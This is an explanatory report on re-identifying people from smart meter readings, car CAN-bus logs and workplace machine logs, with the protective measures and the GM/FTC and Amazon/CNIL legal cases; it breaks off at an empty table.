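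Linking two weeks of records does not by itself reveal anyone's name. To link four weeks, the attacker needs three correct links, and Cretu and colleagues estimate the chance as 0.545 × 0.545 × 0.545, or about 16%. The same calculation gives 0.3% for the best earlier method. They compare both figures with the 5% limit on re-identification risk that a United Nations platform for humanitarian data uses. The new method's figure exceeds that limit, so weekly codes that would have looked safe against the older method no longer do.

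The 16% is a rough estimate that could be too low or too high. It assumes the links are independent, but households with steady routines are probably easy to link every week and those with irregular hours hard to link. In the extreme case, where 54.5% of homes always link correctly and the rest never do, the attacker would rebuild the full four weeks for 54.5% of homes. But a calendar month of 30 or 31 days spans five or six weekly codes, so an exact comparison with a monthly bill takes four or five links, which lowers the estimate under independence to about 9% or 5%. With 67,309 candidates, even three links have only a 2.5% chance of all being correct.

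Low averages are less reassuring if the attacker can tell which matches to trust. The researchers compared the distance to the nearest candidate with the distance to the runner-up, since a clear gap suggests a correct match. With gas and electricity data, a cut-off that let through 5% of the wrong matches kept 63.3% of the right ones. Of every 100 homes, that leaves about 46 correct matches and one wrong one. (The paper gives 39.8 for the correct matches, which does not agree with its own rates.)

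### Why small studies and large ones seem to disagree

*How unique is weekly smart meter data?* (2022), an earlier study of single weeks, seems more cautious. It drew on 15-minute readings from the same Austrian field trial later used for the trait predictions. The researchers split a year into weeks, computed 751 general-purpose statistics for each week, and reduced these to 20 or 25 numbers. They then checked whether the most similar week in the dataset came from the same home. Only a few households were recognisable almost every time. Median accuracy was roughly 16 times the rate of guessing in groups of 25 homes (about 64%) and 35 times in groups of 100 (about 35%).

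This is compatible with the British result, because an average success rate of 54.5% doesn't require any single home to be recognisable every week. The Austrian study also found that most homes were far easier to match than they would be by chance. The most recognisable home had regular blocks of consumption, possibly from a pool pump, that barely changed for months at a time. The least recognisable home also had fairly regular consumption, but nothing distinguished it from other homes.

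The methods also differed a great deal. The Austrian study used statistics that would suit any kind of time series, while Cretu and colleagues trained a network specifically to tell homes apart. Hand-picked statistics can become much less accurate as a dataset grows. Buchmann and colleagues published one such method in 2012, and it re-identified 68% of records in a test with 36 households. When Cretu and colleagues ran it on 5,139 households, it found the right one 0.6% of the time.

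Rocher and colleagues have since proposed a two-parameter formula that predicts this decline from success rates in small tests. For example, if a method finds the right person 99% of the time among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000, the formula predicts about 21% among 10,000. They checked it against 476 accuracy curves from other kinds of data, including faces, locations and phone records, and its predictions for populations ten times larger were typically off by about 5 percentage points. None of the curves came from electricity data, so applying the formula to load profiles is an extrapolation. It is still a better guide for publishers than assuming that the success rate in a small test will hold for a whole city.

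The 2024 network was small, with about 23,000 parameters, and used standard parts. Its accuracy is therefore better read as what a moderately skilled attacker could achieve two years ago than as an upper limit.

### Rounding

Rounding protects well against exact matching but poorly against a network that recognises a household's pattern of use. In the French data, rounding half-hourly readings to the nearest kilowatt removed nearly all uniqueness. In the British data, rounding to two significant digits lowered the network's accuracy only from 54.5% to 53.8%, because the weekly pattern was preserved. Rounding to one digit, so that 0.2567 kWh becomes 0.3, lowered it to 30.0%, but accuracy was still 66.9% when the network also had gas readings.

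Coarse rounding also destroys much of the data's usefulness. The average French half-hourly reading was 725 W, so most readings come out the same when rounded to the kilowatt. Rounding to one significant digit turned 23% of the British electricity readings into zero. Someone testing an energy-saving scheme that cuts consumption by a few per cent could no longer see its effect.

### Changing the codes

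Changing household codes more often gives better protection. Cretu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the weeks under each code and linked each period to the next. Linking accuracy on electricity data rose from 55.5% with weekly codes to 73.6% with two-week codes and about 84% with four-week codes. Two-week codes protect much less than weekly ones, since a single correct link joins four weeks of data.

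Analysts cannot follow a household once its code changes, so a trial that compares one ordinary week with one week of a new tariff needs at least two weeks under the same code. Daily codes would be harder to link, but the data would lose most of its value because a Monday and a Sunday in the same home differ so much. The network's accuracy declined as the gap between the two weeks being linked grew, and dropped steeply after four weeks, so releasing scattered weeks should be a little safer than releasing consecutive ones.

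### Averaging over groups

A publisher can also replace each home's profile with the average profile of a group of similar homes. If every group contains at least k homes, each published record represents at least k households, a property known as k-anonymity. The method keeps the timing of peaks, which forecasters need.

*Inferring the Hidden* (Radovanovic, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether households can be matched to their group's average readings. The study sorted 1,000 London households into groups of between 5 and 200 and averaged their half-hourly readings for 2013. A simulated attacker had the individual profiles and the group averages, and tried to work out which group each home was in. With groups of five, the best attack succeeded about 80 times as often as guessing, which is about 40% of homes because there were 200 groups. With groups of ten, the advantage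 fell to less than 30 times, or under 30% of homes, and it kept falling as the groups grew.

Households with distinctive patterns of electricity use were the easiest to re-identify. One home used little electricity between 4 and 6 a.m., and its use dipped at the end of March, in mid-July and in mid-August. The attack put it in the right group at every group size. A home whose only pattern was higher use in winter could not be told apart from the others in its group.

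The attacker in this test held a full year of each home's half-hourly readings, knew that every home was in one of the groups, and had the group averages for the same year. The 40% is therefore close to a worst case for groups of five. This attacker already knows more about a home than its group average could reveal, so a successful match matters only if the group carries other information, such as a typical income, or lets the attacker connect two datasets.

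A more ordinary threat comes from customers within the group. Navarro-Arribas and Torra (2024), in *Attribute disclosure risk in smart meter data*, point out that customers can identify their likely group by finding the published average closest to their own profile, then subtract their own use from the group's total. If five homes average 400 W and the customer used 300 W, the other four used 1,700 W between them, and none of them can have used more than that. In a group of two, the subtraction gives the other home's reading exactly. In tests on Irish homes and British council buildings, the closest average was the right one at rates mostly above 50% for groups of up to about 40.

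Members can learn much less about each other's use as the group grows. Navarro-Arribas and Torra flagged an averaged reading as risky if the group's second-largest consumer could estimate the largest one's use to within 66%. For Irish electricity data, this covered nearly all readings with a minimum group size of two, 43% with four, 9% with six and 1% with ten. Their counts for a second rule, which flags a reading if the two largest consumers account for more than 60% of the group's use, appear to be inverted. They show most readings as risky even in large groups, but none in groups of two, where the two largest consumers always account for all the use.

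Radovanovic and colleagues measured how much averaging consumption across groups of homes reduces forecast accuracy. They trained models on the group averages to predict each home's consumption for the next day. The best model's average error rose from about 0.110 kWh per half hour with groups of five to 0.124 kWh with groups of 200. The increase is small, but the average home in the sample used only about 0.21 kWh per half hour, so the forecasts were poor even with groups of five. Averaging matters less when a supplier only wants to predict total demand, but it rules out any study of individual households.

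### Adding noise

Rounding, new codes and averaging all leave open the question of what a cleverer attack might do. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead. In the version that Kaya and Gursoy tested, each household adds randomness to its own reading before sending it, so even the utility never sees the true value. The guarantee is that for any two possible readings v₁ and v₂, and any report y,

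$$\frac{\Pr[\Psi(v_1)=y]}{\Pr[\Psi(v_2)=y]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here Ψ is the randomising step, and ε sets the strength of the protection. When ε is small, a report reveals little about the reading behind it, whatever else the attacker knows.

Suppose each household places its monthly use in one of ten bands and ε is 1. In the simplest scheme, a household reports its true band 23% of the time and each of the other nine bands about 8.5% of the time. A report of band 3 is only 2.7 times as likely from a home in band 3 as from a home in any other band. The utility knows these probabilities and can correct for them. With 4,000 homes, it would expect about 341 reports of band 3 even if no home were in that band. If it receives 600, the excess implies that roughly 1,760 homes are in band 3.

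On the London data, this scheme's average error in estimating total monthly consumption was 6.6% at ε = 1, 16% at ε = 0.5 and 96% at ε = 0.1. The error fell to 1% at ε = 4, but protection at that level is weaker, since one reading can make a report up to 55 times as likely as another.

Local differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee with each additional report. *Practical Implications of Implementing Local Differential Privacy for Smart grids* (2025) lists this among the method's unsolved difficulties. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 add up, in the worst case, to ε = 12, which permits a likelihood ratio of about 163,000 and so guarantees very little. A half-hourly meter produces 17,520 readings a year. Because the loss of privacy accumulates, Voyez and colleagues doubt that noise can protect load profiles of unlimited length and keep them useful.

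Noise reduces accuracy less when a trusted organisation keeps the true profiles and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes. Cretu and colleagues favour a related approach, in which analysts send questions to a system that holds the data and never receive the profiles. Households then have to trust whoever runs the system, and small groups remain harder to protect. *Differentially Private Distribution Release of Gaussian Mixture Models via KL-Divergence Minimization* (2025) describes releasing a noisy statistical model of load profiles that analysts can use to generate artificial profiles. The 1,409 profiles in the test fell into six classes, and the two smallest, with 14 and 31 profiles, needed far more noise than the rest.

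## Attribution of driving data to a driver

Data from a shared car, like readings from a family's meter, can reflect the behaviour of any of several people. Every modern car has a vehicle identification number, which EU law can treat as personal data when whoever holds the number can link it to an owner. But the number stays the same whoever is driving, so it doesn't show whether the driver was the owner, a partner, a friend or a teenager in the family.

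*Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues, 2016), which most later work on the subject builds on, describes a case where identifying the driver matters. A camera photographs a car going through a red light, but the driver's face is hidden, and the owner says a friend had borrowed the car. If an insurer's plug-in device was recording data from the CAN bus, the police could compare the pedal and steering movements with earlier recordings of the owner and the friend.

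### How software recognises a driver

People drive the same car in measurably different ways. Hallac, Sharang and colleagues (2017), in *Driver Identification Using Automobile Sensor Data from a Single Turn*, compared three drivers who repeatedly took the same corner in Audi test cars. On average, one began turning the wheel earliest, another turned it furthest, and the third held it longest.

To detect such habits, software first cuts each signal into short windows. Enev and colleagues tried lengths from a fraction of a second to 15 seconds and found that three seconds worked best, with each window overlapping the next by a quarter. The software then reduces each window to features, which are numbers that summarise its shape. Enev and colleagues used 48 per signal, including the highest and lowest values, the spread, and how quickly the signal fluctuated. Suppose two drivers stop at the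 same junction, one with a single long press of the brake and the other with two short dabs. The average pedal position may be the same for both, but the dabs make the signal fluctuate more.

Finally, a classifier is trained on windows of data whose driver is already known. Enev and colleagues trained one for every pair of drivers, 105 in all for 15 people. Each one picks whichever of its two drivers a new recording resembles more, and the recording is attributed to the driver picked most often.

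### Fifteen drivers in Seattle

Seven women and eight men drove the same 2009 saloon around a car park and then along a fixed loop of about 50 miles through Seattle. All started at the same time of day and listened to the same radio station, to keep conditions alike. The researchers trained software to identify the driver using 90% of each person's driving data and tested it on the rest, doing this ten times with a different tenth held back each time. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the software identified the right driver, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

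| Signals used | Car park (8 minutes) | First road section (18 minutes) | Second road section (135 minutes) | All driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator pedal | 15 | 18 | 30 | 31 |
| Steering angle | 31 | 65 | 83 | 87 |
| Brake pedal | 50 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| All sensors | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Once the software had enough driving to learn from, it identified the driver correctly from brake-pedal data alone in all 150 tests, ten for each driver. Even if the tests had been independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. The researchers also chose the window length that worked best on the car-park data. The best setting they tried scored 91%, while the average across all settings was 74%.

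A bigger weakness is that each person drove the course only once, so the software was trained and tested on data from the same afternoon. It may have learned that day's traffic as well as the driver's habits. Two checks suggest that traffic does not fully explain the results. The results held when the researchers trained the software on car park data and tested it on road data, and vice versa. One driver also made five round trips to a nearby town on other days, and the software recognised that driver 91% of the time. The second check is encouraging, but it covered only one person.

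### Finding the signals in raw logs

Enev and colleagues had access to the manufacturer's documentation, which explained how to convert the raw values into pedal positions and speeds. Manufacturers normally keep this encoding secret, and in 2019 a research group in Budapest published two studies of whether that secrecy protects drivers.

In *Extracting vehicle sensor signals from CAN logs for driver re-identification*, Lestyán, Acs and colleagues (2019) identified signals in data from one Opel Astra by reasoning about how cars behave. They found the speed signal by comparing every candidate with the speed from a phone's GPS. To find the pedals, they looked for two signals that were almost never active together, since people seldom brake and accelerate at once. They then trained classifiers on each signal's statistical features and applied them to seven other cars of five makes. In all seven,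 the top-ranked candidate was correct for speed, engine speed and accelerator position.

Most of those cars had no signal for brake pedal position, the most revealing signal in Seattle. The driver test was also small, using only five people picked at random from the 33 who had driven the Astra. The researchers trained a classifier to separate each pair of drivers, and average precision was 77%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

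In *Automatic Driver Identification from In-Vehicle Network Logs*, Remeli, Lestyán and colleagues (2019) treated each byte of each message type as an unknown signal instead of decoding it. They trained a neural network on each of the 72 signals left after filtering and combined the ten best networks. The 33 drivers chose their own routes in and around Budapest. The researchers trained the networks on the first 80% of each recording and tested them on the rest.

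The software correctly separated one driver from all the others 76% of the time with 20 seconds of driving and 85% with two minutes, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely between drivers. The software recognised the easiest driver almost every time but did worse than guessing on the hardest. When it had to identify which of the 33 was driving, it was right at most 40% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. Secret encoding therefore offers little protection against someone who has labelled recordings from the same car.

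### Testing on another day

Many high scores in this field come from testing on the same drives that the software learned from. Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPEST*, measured how much difference this makes, using a public dataset from 2016 in which ten people each made four drives in the same Kia Soul. When they split the recordings at random, so that pieces of every drive appeared in both training and test data, all four methods scored above 99%. When they held back a whole drive for testing, their own method, the best of the four, scored between 41% and 66%, depending on the drive. An earlier neural network scored between 17% and 37%, while guessing would score 10%.

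Neighbouring minutes of a drive share the same traffic, weather and engine state, so a classifier can match a minute to its drive without learning much about the driver. This re-identifies a trip rather than attributing the data to a driver. The lower result of 41–66% is a better guide to how well a classifier would recognise the same driver on another day. Each classification uses only 60 seconds of driving, so using a whole trip should give better results, though minutes from the same trip will often share the same error.

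Musgrove and colleagues reported a much higher score, 91.7%, for 45 truck drivers. But each made only one drive of 40 to 60 minutes, so the software learned from the first 80% of that drive and was tested on the rest. The inputs also included heart rate from a wristband, which ordinary trucks don't record. The score is a fair basis for comparing methods, but it is weak evidence that anyone could recognise the same driver on another day.

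Part of what looks like a driver's personal style may come from the car. In the recordings behind *DriveDNA* (2026), a large dataset for studying driving style, each driver mostly used one car. *DriveDNA* reduced people's driving to numerical summaries, from which a classifier could still identify the vehicle 2.6 times as often as chance.

Kidmose and colleagues criticise the data used in much of this research. Of the six earlier public datasets they reviewed, four had everyone drive the same route, and in a fifth every driver used a different car. A fixed route makes it easier to isolate differences in driving style, but a car thief will rarely follow the owner's usual route. Their own dataset, KCID, covers 16 drivers in four cars and consists mostly of everyday trips in the United States and Denmark. It contains more than a billion messages from trips with one known driver, although two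 of the drivers account for 60% of those messages.

Some KCID recordings cover trips on which people swapped seats. The researchers left these recordings out of their counts because they could not tell from the logs alone who was driving at each moment, even though they had organised the data collection and knew who was in the car.

The road trial tested a small computer that plugs into a 2011 Chevrolet Traverse and sends false messages on the vehicle's data bus to stop the accelerator from working, while leaving the brakes and steering alone. This worked at up to 35 miles per hour. The device was meant to act when a stranger was driving, but in the trial somebody used a joystick to signal this. The trial is therefore evidence that a device on the bus can intervene in the driving, but not that it can recognise the driver.

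A simpler aim is to detect whether the driver is used to the car. *Dude, Who's Driving My Car?* (2025) tried this with raw CAN data from three vehicles, and a random forest was the most accurate method on each. This approach needs no list of named drivers, so it suits theft alarms. But it could flag a friend who has borrowed the car and miss a thief who owns the same model.

### Two drivers or a million

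Most of these experiments are closed-set, meaning that the true driver is always one of the candidates. The software only has to choose the best match and can be right even if the match is poor. In open-set identification, the driver may not be among the candidates, so the software must also determine whether the best match is good enough.

In *Driver2vec*, Yang, Hallac and colleagues (2021) tested both versions on 51 volunteers in a driving simulator, using ten seconds of driving for each decision. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

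| Candidates | True driver always among them | "None of the above" also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 68 |
| 3 | 74 | 62 |
| 4 | 67 | 59 |
| 5 | 63 | 56 |

With all 51 drivers as candidates, accuracy was 15%, because each extra candidate is another person who may drive like the target. The simulator also recorded lane position and the distance to other vehicles, which many cars do not record. With speed and acceleration alone, accuracy in telling two drivers apart fell to 66%.

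Enev and colleagues ran one open-set check. They left the driver who had made the extra trips out of the training data, then tested the software on those trips. It spread its answers almost evenly over the other 14 people. The researchers concluded that the method can reliably tell when a driver is not in the database. One driver is too few to support that conclusion, though the result is encouraging.

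Identifying an unknown driver among millions is much harder. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the software wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. The lowest rate Musgrove and colleagues report for the truck drivers is 1.5%. If that rate held for a whole city, comparing an unnamed recording with a database of a million drivers would return the right person 98.5% of the time, along with about 15,000 others. The real list would probably be much longer, since the 1.5% comes from tests within a single drive.

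Auxiliary data can shorten the list of candidate drivers. Enev and colleagues suggest using the car's rough location. If only 200 people could plausibly have been driving, a 1.5% error rate gives about three false matches, which an investigator could check by other means. The search also needs a database of driving data labelled by driver, which manufacturers and insurers may be able to build but a stranger who finds a single log cannot.

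A household with two drivers is a realistic case and the easiest one, because the candidates are known, they use the same car, and each has driven it many times. Using data from a single turn, Hallac and colleagues could tell two drivers apart with 76.9% accuracy, averaged over 12 turns, and identify one of five drivers with 50.1% accuracy. A trip contains many turns, and if the errors were independent, a majority vote over five of them would be right about 92% of the time for two drivers. This is an upper estimate, because a driver who is in a hurry may take every corner differently that day. Accuracy for two drivers also varied by turn, from 55% on one motorway slip road to 96% on a rural turn.

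Two people in a household may be hard to tell apart if they drive alike. The observer also needs some trips whose driver is known. Without them, software might sort a family's trips into two groups, but the observer could not tell which group belongs to which person. One dated receipt or a phone that connects to the car may be enough to match the groups to the people.

### Named accounts and the General Motors case

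Companies that run connected-car services seldom need these techniques to match a trip to a customer. The owner opens an account with a name and an address, and the company links the account to the car's identification number, so each trip is recorded under the owner's name.

Driving data can be used to calculate a driving score, which rates how risky someone's driving seems. Scores are usually based on a few kinds of event. Enev and colleagues noted that the insurer Progressive counted hard braking, high speed and driving between midnight and 4 a.m. These events are easy to detect but hard to interpret. Kidmose and colleagues point out that a sudden stop may come from a careless driver or from a careful one who has just avoided an accident, and that it is impossible to tell which from the data alone.

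General Motors offered scoring through Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar connected-car service that it presented to customers as a way to improve their driving. Smart Driver had about 10.3 million enrolments and recorded events such as hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that General Motors also collected cars' precise locations, sometimes as often as every three seconds, and that many customers did not understand what they had signed up for.

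General Motors sold driving data to LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, two data brokers that supply insurers. According to the FTC, insurers used the resulting reports to set prices and to refuse cover. In March 2024 the *New York Times* described the file that LexisNexis held on a man near Seattle who leased a Chevrolet Bolt and whose insurance had gone up by 21%. The file listed 640 trips over six months, with the start and end time, the distance, and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration on each.

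One man's file of driving data was in his name but covered trips that either he or his wife had made. The account linked the data to a customer, but nobody had worked out who was driving on each trip. That may not matter to an insurer pricing a shared policy, but it matters a great deal if the couple divorces and one partner's record at a new insurer includes the other's night shifts or hard braking.

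General Motors stopped the sales and closed Smart Driver in 2024. Texas sued the company that August, and the FTC announced its own complaint and a proposed settlement in January 2025. The final FTC order, of January 2026, runs for 20 years and has these main terms:

- For five years, General Motors may not give location or driver-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that covers brokers of this kind.
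- For the full 20 years, it must get customers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to the emergency services.
- Customers must be able to obtain their data, have it deleted, and turn off the collection of precise location where the car allows it.

The order applies to named customers' data whether or not anyone can prove who was driving, so better driver-recognition software would not weaken it.

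### Where the car went

Speed and steering data can sometimes reveal a car's route even after the coordinates are deleted from the log. Speed multiplied by time gives the distance travelled, and speed and steering together show roughly how sharply the car turned. Suppose a car drives 300 metres, turns right, continues for 1.1 kilometres and turns left. Many places in a city may fit the first turn, but fewer fit both turns and both distances, and each further turn rules out more.

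*CAN-Trace Attack* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs routes from only speed and accelerator position. Its method turns the log into a graph of the drive and searches a road map for a matching shape, allowing for gaps in the data. *CANTraj* (2026) compares six published attacks of this kind on the same recordings, which cover 3,675 drives and almost 86,000 kilometres. It also tests coarser data as a defence. Rounding the steering angle to 10 degrees, or the speed to one metre per second, left the map-based attacks largely effective because, as with load profiles, rounding preserves the overall pattern of the readings.

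Such attacks weaken the common precaution of withholding a trip's exact start and end points. For the main fixed route in KCID, Kidmose and colleagues published a petrol station as the starting point instead of the private home where the trips began. They argue that this precaution prevents anyone from pinpointing the car, but it is less effective if someone can decode the car's speed and steering signals.

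People may be identifiable from their routes. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) found that an attacker with very little outside information could re-identify a significant fraction of people in trip data without identifiers. People who often visited places that few others go to were most at risk, and a privacy measure used in real data-donation projects did not protect them reliably.

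Routes can also help identify which member of a household is driving. Two partners may brake in much the same way, but if only one of them works at the hospital and the car parks there at 7 a.m. every weekday, that partner is probably driving. This inference needs no pedal data, but it is wrong on days when the other partner gives them a lift.

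## Attribution of machine logs to a worker

Naming the person behind an entry in a factory log usually takes two tables, whereas recognising a driver from pedal movements takes labelled recordings and a trained classifier. One table is the machine log, and the other is a record employers already keep, such as logins, shift rosters or badge readings from doors and tool cabinets. Anyone who holds both can join them by matching rows that share a time and a place, as the manager in the press 7 example did with the shift roster.

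Errors in this method come from inaccurate or incomplete records. A controller whose clock runs six minutes fast will log a 13:57 stop as 14:03, and the join will then attribute a morning-shift event to the afternoon operator. A roster records the planned shifts, so it misses last-minute swaps. A login identifies whose card opened the session, but a colleague may have worked in that session for hours afterwards. The join returns a name every time with no measure of confidence, whereas a classifier can give a weak match a low score.

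### Three operators sharing a cell

A cell is a group of machines that a few people run together. Suppose Amira, Ben and Carla run a cell containing a lathe, a milling machine and a washing machine without logging in. The milling machine stops at 11:20 and starts again at 11:34. The roster narrows the possible operators to three, so a manager who picks one at random has a one-in-three chance of being right.

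The factory also has a locked cabinet that releases cutting tools to anyone with a badge. Its record shows that Ben took out a new cutter at 11:17, and the milling machine's controller logged a tool change at 11:19. From these two records, the manager can identify Ben as the operator. But the tool change also makes it less likely that the stop was a break, because an operator who has just fitted a new cutter may well spend a quarter of an hour measuring the first part.

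Suppose three operators each ran one of three machines, with no record of who ran which, and all three machines stopped at 11:20 and restarted at 11:34. If the stop was a break, a manager can tell that all three operators took it without knowing who ran which machine. Privacy researchers call this a homogeneity attack. It is the standard objection to k-anonymity, which guarantees only that each group has at least k members. A group protects its members only if they behaved differently, and even then the protection can be weak. If only two of the machines had stopped, there would be a two-in-three chance that any given operator had taken the break, which is enough for a manager to question them.

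Groups also protect less over time, because rosters change. Suppose the manager adds up the cell's unexplained idle minutes for each shift and treats the total T as

$$T = m + a_1 + a_2 + a_3$$

where m is the idle time that the machines cause and each a is the idle time that one operator adds. When Amira, Ben and Carla work together, the average is 40 minutes. When Dev replaces Carla it is 55. Everything else in the sum is the same, so the manager can put the extra 15 minutes down to the difference between Dev and Carla, without any record of who stood where.

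This comparison takes a fair amount of data. If shift totals typically vary by 20 minutes either way, the average of 16 shifts is uncertain by about 5 minutes, and the difference between two of these averages by about 7. A 15-minute gap is then roughly twice its own uncertainty, so 32 shifts would be enough to make a manager suspicious, but the suspicion could still be wrong. Dev may cover for Carla only on Mondays, when the machines start cold, or only when the cell is making an awkward part. The formula would attribute the effect of those conditions to Dev.

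### Event logs and process mining

Some employers analyse their logs with process mining, a family of methods that use software records to reconstruct how work actually flows. Each row of the input, called an event log, needs an activity, a time and a case, such as an order number. Many systems also record the person or machine that did the work. One order might have three rows: picked at 10:02 by worker 17, packed at 10:09 by worker 5, and loaded at 10:30 by worker 22. The software groups the rows by order, draws each order's path and shows where orders wait.

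The same table works as a timesheet when it is grouped by worker. Worker 17's rows show when the first pick of the day happened, how long each pick took and where the gaps are. An engineer can use the table to find a bottleneck, and a supervisor can use it to find a slow picker by changing only the grouping.

Researchers measure re-identification risk in event logs much as they do in load profiles, by counting the cases whose sequence of events is unique. In a hospital log, a case is usually a patient, so a unique sequence may point to one person. In a warehouse log, a case is an order, so a unique sequence points to a parcel. Every case could be unique in a warehouse log that is harmless to staff, while a log with no unique cases could still contain a complete record of worker 17's month. For employees, the relevant measure is how easily someone can work out who worker 17 is.

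Matching a worker code to a named person may be easy. In a warehouse with 200 workers, half of them on shift on any given day, a colleague who remembers whether a particular person was at work on each of ten days knows one of 1,024 possible attendance patterns. If people's shifts were independent, the chance that anyone else shared the pattern would be under 20%. In practice people work in teams, so ten days might narrow the search only to a team of twelve. But a single sick day can distinguish one member from the rest and link the code to a name, and every other record under that code can then be attributed to that person.

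Leaving workers out of a log does not always keep them anonymous. GS1's event format, for example, does not list the worker, but if only one person is on duty at packing station 4, anyone with the roster can identify them from the event's place and time.

### Forklifts, excavators and machine tools

Many forklift trucks start only after the driver enters a code or presents a card, a rule that employers justify by the need to keep untrained people off them. Fleet software can then link that driver to everything the truck records, including its position. These records can reveal more than the truck's work. For example, if a truck stands beside the canteen for twelve minutes every morning, its driver is probably taking a break there. Once the driver steps off, the truck's position no longer shows where the driver goes.

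Recognising operators from how they handle the controls would be useful mainly where several people share a login, or where an employer suspects that someone is using a borrowed card. The evidence from cars is suggestive at most, and recognition scores from cars can't be assumed to apply to an excavator or a forklift without testing on those machines.

Logs from some machines are probably easier to attribute to a worker than logs from others. A forklift driver makes the same short movements in the same building hundreds of times a week, which gives software many comparable examples. An excavator operator uses two joysticks almost continuously, perhaps in a distinctive way, but the ground probably affects the signals at least as much. One operator digging clay in the morning and sand in the afternoon could look like two people. On a computer-controlled lathe, the program moves the cutter,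 so most of the motor data describes the program. The remaining data can reflect the operator's actions, such as the delay before pressing start and any turn of the dial that slows the cut.

Employers also vary in how much of this data they keep. Sergeeva and colleagues interviewed three experts, one for each type of machine work in their project. The experts said that digitalisation was low and varied between service providers, and that common rules for sharing data were still under discussion. These interviews are evidence that practice varies, but three are too few to establish what is typical.

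The headsets and cameras that the project was developing would collect more data and new kinds of data. A headset can record gaze and small hand movements, and Sergeeva and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such movements can be used to identify a user and draw conclusions about the user's health. They also point out that developers would need recordings from real operations to adapt their AI models, and that nobody could remove a bystander's data afterwards. Presumably, nobody could remove the operator's data either.

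### Predicting mistakes from a control-room log

A control-room log records an operator's decisions more directly than a machine log does. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested what someone could infer from such a log. They asked 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each volunteer faced faults of increasing difficulty, from a failed automatic pressure control to a reactor at risk of overheating while many alarms went off. Because operators may find eye trackers and caps that measure brain activity intrusive, the researchers used only what the plant's own software could record.

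Researchers used the logs to count the alarms that went off, the alarms the operator acknowledged, and the plant diagrams the operator opened. They also timed how quickly the operator took manual control and how long the correction took. A statistical model then classified each run as a success or failure. With data from 87 participants, it classified 89.5% of runs correctly. It identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of the runs it marked as failures had failed.

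Those scores are good, but they depend mostly on which fault occurred, not on what the operator did. About 72% of the test runs succeeded, so always predicting success would have scored 72%. The model estimated success rates of about 99% for the easiest fault, 83% for the middle one and 35% for the hardest. Someone who knew only which fault had occurred, and predicted failure for the hardest and success for the others, would therefore have been right about 82% of the time. The log's data on the operator's conduct and the alarms added seven or eight percentage points.

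The number of alarms was the most informative item. In the hardest fault, however, a run counted as a failure if the reactor set off its highest temperature alarm, which was presumably included in that number. The count also covered the whole run. The 89.5% is therefore better evidence that software can sort finished runs than that it could warn anyone in time, which is the use that Amazu and colleagues propose. How quickly the operator took manual control, which a supervisor might check first, did not help the model at all.

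Equipment also affected the outcome. One group used a basic alarm system, and another used a system that filtered out less important alarms. For the hardest fault, the model's estimated success rate was 22% with the basic system and 52% with the filter. A third group had the filter and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI assistant that detected faults and suggested steps. Their estimated success rates were 36% and 31%. A manager who compared the groups' error rates without knowing about the equipment would have mistaken differences between alarm systems for differences between people.

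Data about one person over time may reveal more than data about a group. Amazu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Braarud in which software estimated workload from speech and system data. It was right 61% of the time for crews, and 72% on average when trained on a single operator. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an employer who first attributes logs to individual workers can make better inferences by training the software on each worker's history.

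Real plants may be harder to analyse than simulators. Amazu and colleagues report that plants store records of manual interventions but rarely analyse them, and that an earlier analysis of a gas company's records had problems because of how the company had recorded them. These difficulties protect operators only by accident, and a better logging system would remove that protection.

### Amazon's French warehouses

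Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, used scanner logins to attribute scans to individual workers. BCLP notes that line managers saw each employee's indicators in real time. The legal dispute was about how closely the company could examine the time between scans and how long it could keep the results.

CNIL, the French regulator, inspected the company's offices and two warehouses in November 2019 after press reports about the company's practices. It also received complaints from employees. Its decision of 27 December 2023 concerned three indicators. "Stow Machine Gun" was the 1.25-second indicator, "idle time" was the ten-minute one, and "latency under ten minutes" covered interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

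The GDPR allows an employer to process personal data for a legitimate interest, provided that the processing is necessary and does not weigh too heavily on the people concerned. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed close control of its operations but found the three indicators excessive, because the company already had many other real-time measures and workers might have to justify any interruption, however short. It also considered the scale of the system, which covered every scanner task done by several thousand people, and concluded that the system put them under continuous pressure.

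Amazon's retention of the data also breached the rule that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. Amazon used the stored data and indicators to reassign and coach staff, plan shifts and assess each worker weekly. CNIL argued that supervisors can see in the live data when a worker needs help, and that weekly statistics for each person are enough for planning, assessment and training.

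The €32 million fine also covered problems that had little to do with scanners. Until April 2020, the company had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy. Its notices about video surveillance were incomplete. Several people also shared one account for the video software, and the account had a weak password. CNIL objected to the sharing because it made it harder to trace who had done what.

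### The decision of the Council of State

Amazon appealed in March 2024, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State ruled that all three indicators were lawful because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions. The official summary of the ruling is in *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's highest administrative courts.

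PPC Land, which quotes the ruling in translation, reports the court's reasons for accepting each indicator. The court regarded the 1.25-second indicator as a way to find handling errors. This indicator did not pressure anyone to work faster, and it applied to only one of the four tasks that workers do with a scanner. The court accepted the idle time indicator because it counted only pauses longer than ten minutes and did not govern legally required breaks. It accepted the latency indicator because it covered only the periods just before and just after scheduled breaks.

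That last description differs from the summary by CNIL, the regulator, which treats latency as any interruption of one to ten minutes during a task and does not mention scheduled breaks. Some invented pauses illustrate the difference.

| Time between two scans | On CNIL's account | On the court's account |
|---|---|---|
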